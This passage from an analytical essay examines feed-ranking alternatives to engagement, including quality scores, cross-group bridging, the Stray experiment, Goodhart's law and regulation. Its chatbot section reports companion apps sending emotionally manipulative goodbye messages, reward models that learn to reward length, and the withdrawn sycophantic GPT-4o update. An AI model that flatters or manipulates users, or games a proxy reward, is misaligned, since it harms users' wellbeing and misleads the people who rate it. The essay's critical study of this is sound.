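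These experiments are the best evidence that quality can be good for business, but they cover rather easy cases. The terms that mattered most in Facebook's holdout dealt with clickbait and "ad farms" (websites that exist mainly to show advertisements), which hardly anyone defends. We can't tell from the results whether users would stay longer if a platform scored political commentary for quality, or whether they would accept its scores.

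Someone has to define quality, and users may not share the company's definition, as Iyer found with hate speech. A company that trains a classifier on its own definition will apply that definition to billions of posts. Iyer answers the charge of social engineering by saying that "not making a choice is still a choice." He is right that an engagement formula also favors some posts over others, but that doesn't give a company the authority to judge which political posts are good.

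Iyer starts with harms that most people agree a platform should not reward, such as bullying and misinformation. A company can then check its scores against users' experiences. Meta regularly asked people whether they had encountered bullying, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Such surveys can reveal harassment that a classifier misses because it has no information about the relationship between two people. They work well for bullying, since the victim usually knows that it happened, but less well for misinformation, because people who believe a false story will not report it.

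### Approval across groups

If neither the company nor the reader should decide alone which political posts are good, a platform could rank posts higher when opposing groups both approve of them. Aviv Ovadya proposed this kind of ranking in a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, and he and Luke Thorburn later developed it into a wider research program. Iyer has adopted the idea in his work with others. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 Facebook study in which comments that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that engaged only one side.

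The way a platform combines the groups' opinions makes a large difference. Here are three invented posts and the share of each of two equally large groups that approves of them:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post C: attack on Group 2's party | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Post D: proposal for a compromise | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Post E: puppy video | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

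The attack ranks above the compromise by average approval, because enthusiasm in one group makes up for dislike in the other. The compromise ranks well ahead if the platform instead uses the minimum, the approval of whichever group likes the post less. A politician who wants to reach people under this rule has to avoid alienating the other side.

The best-known use of this idea is Community Notes, a program on X in which users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Its core model splits each rating into parts:

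predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The leniency term accounts for people who rate everything generously. The last term, for shared viewpoint, is large when a rater and a note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The software finds the values that best reproduce the ratings people have given, without anyone labeling raters as left or right, so a viewpoint is a position on whatever divides the raters most. The quality term captures the approval that leniency and shared viewpoint cannot explain.

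Suppose 90 percent of one side and 10 percent of the other call a note helpful, while 75 percent of each side call a second note helpful. If nine in ten raters belong to the first side, the first note has more approval overall, 82 percent to 75. If the overall average is 0.5, leniency is zero and the two sides' viewpoints are +1 and −1, the model can fit the first note's ratings with a viewpoint of 0.4 and a quality of zero, since 0.5 + 0.4 is 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 is 0.1. The second note gets a viewpoint of zero and a quality of 0.25, so it ranks higher.

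The quality term behaves more like an average that counts both sides equally than like the minimum, so a note with 90 and 10 percent approval would still score slightly above one with 45 and 45. X shows neither because it requires a high quality score. In 2022 the company's researchers found that notes with support across viewpoints were rated more helpful and were better at correcting false information.

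Community Notes has an easier task than a feed because it judges notes that all try to do the same thing. A feed has to compare very different kinds of posts, and in the table above the puppy video beats both political posts on either measure. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found evidence of this problem in a dataset of 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging could raise the quality of the top-ranked websites, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

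This is a serious objection to using bridging across a whole feed, since bridging is meant to improve political argument rather than hide it. The researchers suggest taking topics into account. For example, a platform could compare posts about abortion only with each other. It would then have to decide separately how much of the feed each topic should get, because that can't be determined from approval across groups.

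### The test on three platforms

The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on these alternatives from outside the companies. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds and sent the posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged, so both groups experienced the same delay.

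The average reduction in affective polarization was small, and the five rankings worked in quite different ways:

| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not statistically significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
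| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not statistically significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not statistically significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | −0.044 |

Only Diverse Approval ranked posts by approval across groups. A language model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post's score was the lower of the two estimates and had to be at least 3. The software replaced political posts with other political posts, so the feed did not fill with non-political ones.

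Its estimated effect was to reduce polarization, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is only weak evidence against bridging, because the researchers had not systematically checked the language model's predictions against what people in each party thought. The two rankings with significant effects used the tone of posts or the credibility of their sources, so they were closer to quality scores. The experiment therefore supports quality scores more than approval across groups, although it did not establish that any one ranking worked better than the others.

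Across all five rankings, trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but empathy with the other party and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, although Diverse Approval reduced time spent there. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

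Participants also reported somewhat worse experiences. Stray and his co-authors describe this as an increase in negative experiences, but their measure combined two questions about good experiences, such as learning something useful, with two about bad ones. The score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, which could mean more bad experiences, fewer good ones or both. Most of the fall came from the Challenging Stereotypes and Add News rankings. The researchers suggest that news can be upsetting, and that these rankings may have removed posts people valued.

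Add News reduced affective polarization about as much as any ranking in the experiment, but it also lowered the experience score the most, by 0.068 standard deviations. A platform that chose its ranking by how users rated their experience might well reject it.

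## Proxy objectives in feeds and AI systems, and rules to limit them

It is much easier for a platform to measure how users rate their feed than to measure whether the feed is good for them or for society. If the platform optimizes the ratings instead of the outcome it wants, the ratings become a proxy objective. Engagement is also a proxy, as are the survey predictions, quality scores and cross-group approval that Iyer prefers.

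In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually quote a looser version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

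Regressional Goodhart happens because a platform that picks posts with high scores also picks posts whose scores are mistakenly high. One platform reported a 0.2 correlation between its survey predictions and the actual answers. If the relationship is linear, posts with predictions three standard deviations above average would typically get answers only 0.6 standard deviations above average.

Every inexact measure has this problem, but it isn't always serious. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the harm depends on how extreme the errors can be. The problem is mild if the errors follow a normal distribution, but if huge errors are more common than hugely valuable posts, the highest-scoring posts can get worse as their scores rise.

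In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works for ordinary posts but fails for unusual ones, which ranking often brings to the top. A post with ten comments may well be more interesting than a post with none, but a post with ten thousand may contain a fight. What a high comment count indicates also depends on the subject. In *A World Without Caesars* (DiResta, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), Iyer says that the night-out photo with the most comments might be a great photo, but health information is "meant to be boring," and a lot of debate about it may be a bad sign. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the system's behavior changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

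Causal Goodhart occurs when a platform raises the metric without affecting the goal. Suppose loyalty leads users to comment more. A platform that notices the correlation might prompt everyone to comment, and get more comments without making users more loyal.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals, such as the publishers and politicians in Iyer's argument. The formula that BuzzFeed complained about was meant to improve on time spent, so a new proxy can fail much as the old one did. Predicting comments more accurately would not have helped, because publishers would still have been trying to attract comments.

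### When a proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a different weakness, using a feed as their example. The feed's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, post diversity and community well-being. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, they tell the software to maximize only revenue and engagement quality.

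Users' attention is limited, so the feed can't have unlimited amounts of everything. In the model, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, and the feed's true value is their sum. The feed starts out chronological, with plenty of diversity and well-being. With invented starting numbers, and a floor of zero for each quantity, it could develop like this:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
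|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while true value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. A company that stopped checking before the decline would conclude that its proxy worked well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the eventual loss can be as large as you like, whichever attributes the designers include, as long as they leave out at least one. The proof assumes that raising any attribute eventually becomes impossible or not worth the loss in the others. It also assumes that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low (in the table, attributes cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage) and that the software optimizes the same proxy indefinitely. Real platforms revise their formulas, and users who get little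 from a feed can leave, so the theorem works better as a warning about fixed targets than as a forecast for any particular feed.

They also find two ways to avoid the loss. If the software can hold the neglected attributes constant, improving a suitable proxy improves true value. The designers can also keep revising the proxy to target whatever is most worth improving at the time, which works if the software wastes nothing and doesn't change the feed too much between revisions. In the table, the designers would stop pushing revenue and engagement quality when all four quantities reached 5.

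In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cite both papers and call for new measures of conflict, such as surveys of affective polarization. They write that an imperfect metric can help "as long as it is not used strongly as a model objective." On this view, a platform could use such a survey to check whether a redesign had made conflict worse, but it shouldn't rank posts mainly by their predicted effect on the survey answers.

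### Whether Iyer's alternatives are safer

The warning also applies to quality, which Iyer told Hendrix platforms should optimize for instead of engagement. He said every such effort he had seen had produced a positive outcome, but that there was no established best practice for measuring users' perceptions of quality. These encouraging results came mostly from adding quality signals to formulas that still relied on engagement. A proxy is least likely to fail when a platform gives it little weight, so the results don't show what would happen if quality became the main target.

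Iyer's alternatives will probably still fail less badly. Survey answers from a random sample reflect what people value better than replies do, and a few very active fans can't dominate them. Outrage is also a less reliable way to score well, since a publisher that insults half its readers may get many comments but won't get approval from both halves.

Using several signals helps too, because they tend to be wrong about different posts. For this reason, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri recommend combining surveys, content analysis and engagement when measuring conflict. Combining signals in a ranking formula is less safe, because a weighted sum lets a very high score on one signal make up for low scores on the others.

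*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which even a small reward for an intermediate step keeps software at that step forever, so it never reaches the goal. A dating app could have this problem if its software got a small reward for each day that two people exchanged messages. The rewards would stop once a couple got together and deleted the app, so the software could score higher by keeping them single. The dating app Hinge asks users how their dates went, which measures something closer to the goal.

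The first argument against the alternatives is that people could game them. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri describe networks of fake accounts that make posts look popular to fool ranking algorithms. The people who run them could also create accounts that pose as members of the other side to fake approval across groups. Publishers could learn to imitate the style that a quality classifier rewards without checking their facts any better.

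Companies can also choose a proxy that suits them. They already test survey wordings, and "quality" is an even more flexible word. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* presents the news aggregator Sill as an example of a quality-based algorithm, although Sill ranks links by how many times people in a user's network have shared them, which is a measure of engagement. The same commentary describes the video platform Dailymotion as bridging because it recommends videos with strong or different opinions on topics a user enjoys. But bridging means finding posts that both sides approve of, which is different from showing people opposing opinions.

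Finally, each alternative contains value judgments that users can't easily see. Someone has to decide which groups count as opposed and how much weight to give their agreement. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri say that conflict is sometimes necessary to achieve justice, but a campaign for an unpopular minority could do badly in a feed that rewarded approval from everyone.

The alternatives look like better proxies than comments and shares, mainly because they are harder to get by provoking people. There is much less reason to think a platform could make one of them its main objective and never revisit it.

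### Chatbots and the limits of asking users

AI chatbots have no feed to rank, but companies can still design them to keep people talking. Iyer and seven co-authors address this in *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a report on what courts should order companies to do when plaintiffs win. The designs they say courts could target include replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation, and features that imitate a human and make a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree with users. They recommend that minors get a version without human-like features by default.

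Research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that many companion apps, which offer users a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, responded to goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), users then stayed longer and wrote more, with engagement after the goodbye increasing up to 14-fold. A company that measured only engagement would count these messages as successful.

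In a statement published by USC Marshall, Iyer said that courts could now require technology companies to compete on improving people's lives, not just on keeping them engaged. Others have compared chatbots with feeds more directly. Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, complained that chatbots end their answers with a question to get another question out of him, according to BusinessGhana's *AI chatbots are juicing engagement instead of being useful, Instagram co-founder warns*. Brady and Finkel, who have studied polarization on social media for years, write in the Miami Herald that they see a familiar pattern in the AI industry.

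But a chatbot can go wrong even if no one optimizes it for time spent. Developers typically collect human judgments of a limited number of answers, train a "reward model" to predict how people would judge other answers, and train the chatbot to score well on those predictions. Platforms do something similar when they predict survey responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of how this can fail. If informative answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the chatbot will give longer answers that are no better.

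In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but users who tried it in experiments seemed to like it.

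This case is awkward for Iyer because the users were giving explicit ratings, and those ratings were still a bad proxy. A thumbs-up is a weaker test than the surveys he favors, though, because users choose whether to give one and do so right after the answer. A survey can go to a random sample and ask for a more considered judgment than whether an answer was pleasing.

More reflection might not solve the problem either. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes an experiment in which people used sycophantic AI for three weeks. They became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Yet when participants could choose among response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not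 because it gave better advice.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to continue it, and suggest that features that draw people into a relationship with an AI may not support their long-term well-being. Surveys can help when people want something they don't like, but they help less when people like something that is bad for them, as can happen with flattery. In the three-week experiment, asking people which chatbot they preferred would have favored the sycophantic one, but asking about the rest of their social lives revealed a downside. This supports using broad surveys of users' lives to check a chatbot, even if the developer trains it on ratings of individual answers.

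### Standards set outside the company

Companies may know about these problems but have little reason to fix them if doing so would lose them users. Iyer proposes minimum standards for all of them, modeled on building codes. He told Hendrix that we don't hold builders responsible for every bad thing that happens in a building, but we do if they use flammable materials. He compares optimizing for children's engagement to building with cheaper materials, which lets one company undercut the others. He thinks many executives would give up the practice if their competitors had to do the same.

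The Neely Center's design code recommends that platforms optimize ranking for quality rather than engagement, especially in important conversations, and respect what users say they want even when their behavior suggests otherwise. It also recommends that companies publish the results of product experiments. Iyer prefers specific rules to a general duty to act in children's interests because officials could use a vague duty as grounds for suppressing content they dislike, such as posts by LGBTQ+ people.

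*Better Feeds*, a March 2025 Knight-Georgetown Institute report with Iyer among its 16 authors, recommends requiring companies to disclose how their algorithms work and assess their long-term effects, with public audits. Long-term assessment matters because most experiments end too soon to show whether a proxy has drifted from its goal. According to the institute's later commentary, a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms don't run any holdout for longer than three months. Companies also tend to overestimate the benefits of the changes they launch, because the version that wins a test often did well partly by chance. They can correct for this by using one part of the data to choose the winner and another to measure its effect. Small platforms may not have enough users for large, long holdouts, so requiring them of every platform could favor the biggest companies.

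Chapman and colleagues, who reviewed nearly 100 earlier legal remedies, go further. They recommend that courts require holdouts, surveys run by independent organizations, and an outside monitor who can audit the company. They would also require companies to align staff goals and pay with the remedy's purpose, which would address the bonuses that often reward engagement.

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri also want people outside the companies to help choose the measures. They argue that society, not platforms, must decide how to judge conflict. An outside survey is harder for a company to reword in its favor, and it can reveal harm the ranking formula leaves out. But Goodhart's law applies to regulators' measures as well. If a company is fined for poor survey results, its staff will look for the easiest way to improve the results, which may not be the best way to improve the product. Regulators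 would need to revise their measures periodically, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend for software.

### The free-speech objection

Iyer presents design rules as a way to avoid deciding what people may say. In *Is Internet Content Too Engaging?* (2025), the law professor Jane Bambauer argues that rules against "addictive" design still regulate speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court explained that laws on how platforms organize or prioritize content interfere with their editorial discretion. Users also have a right to receive speech, and personalized feeds help them find it. Bambauer says a government would have to prove that the harm is real and that the rule directly reduces it, and she finds the evidence on social media and mental health too mixed to meet that standard.

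She points out that in Meta's internal research on teenage girls, most users said Instagram had no effect on them or made things better. Recalling similar figures, Iyer told Hendrix that about 30 percent of teenagers with body image issues said Instagram harmed them and 35 percent said it helped, but he argued that helping the second group does nothing for the first. Harm to some users is a good reason to fix a product, but it doesn't show that a particular ranking rule would help, which is what a court would want to know. Experiments on polarization have found only small effects, so that evidence is just as hard to use.

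Plaintiffs reply that they are suing companies for choosing to promote posts, not for what users wrote. Bambauer answers that choosing what to promote is normal editorial work, like deciding which stories go at the top of a front page. Chapman and colleagues report that courts have since increasingly let such claims proceed, and that by mid-2026 a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million and a California jury had awarded $6 million in a case against Meta and Google. But awarding damages doesn't settle whether a court may dictate how a feed ranks posts.

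Iyer also suggests that governments could get around the legal problem by recommending good design, as they recommend eating vegetables. App stores or schools could then adopt the standards. This would raise fewer free-speech concerns, but a voluntary code can't stop a company from ignoring it to gain an advantage over competitors that follow it.

Bambauer also objects that platforms compete by being engaging. TikTok grew by building a better algorithm, and when Meta gave some users chronological feeds, they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Limits on engagement could therefore protect today's largest companies from new rivals. Cooper and Arnao argue instead that weak competition lets dominant platforms maximize engagement without caring about users' experience. Meta's experiment also gives Iyer an argument for common rules, since it suggests that a platform that gives up engagement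 on its own will lose users to rivals.

A ban on ranking political posts by predicted comments is easier to defend than a legal duty to rank by quality. The ban would apply to political posts regardless of their message, although it would still limit how a platform arranges speech. A duty to rank by quality would require someone to define quality, which brings back the judgments about content that Iyer wants to avoid. Jacob Mchangama, who runs the Future of Free Speech project at Vanderbilt University, supports designing platforms to bring people together. But he told DiResta that amplifying posts on clearly ideological grounds raises free-speech concerns, and that giving users more say would limit a platform's power to skew the conversation.
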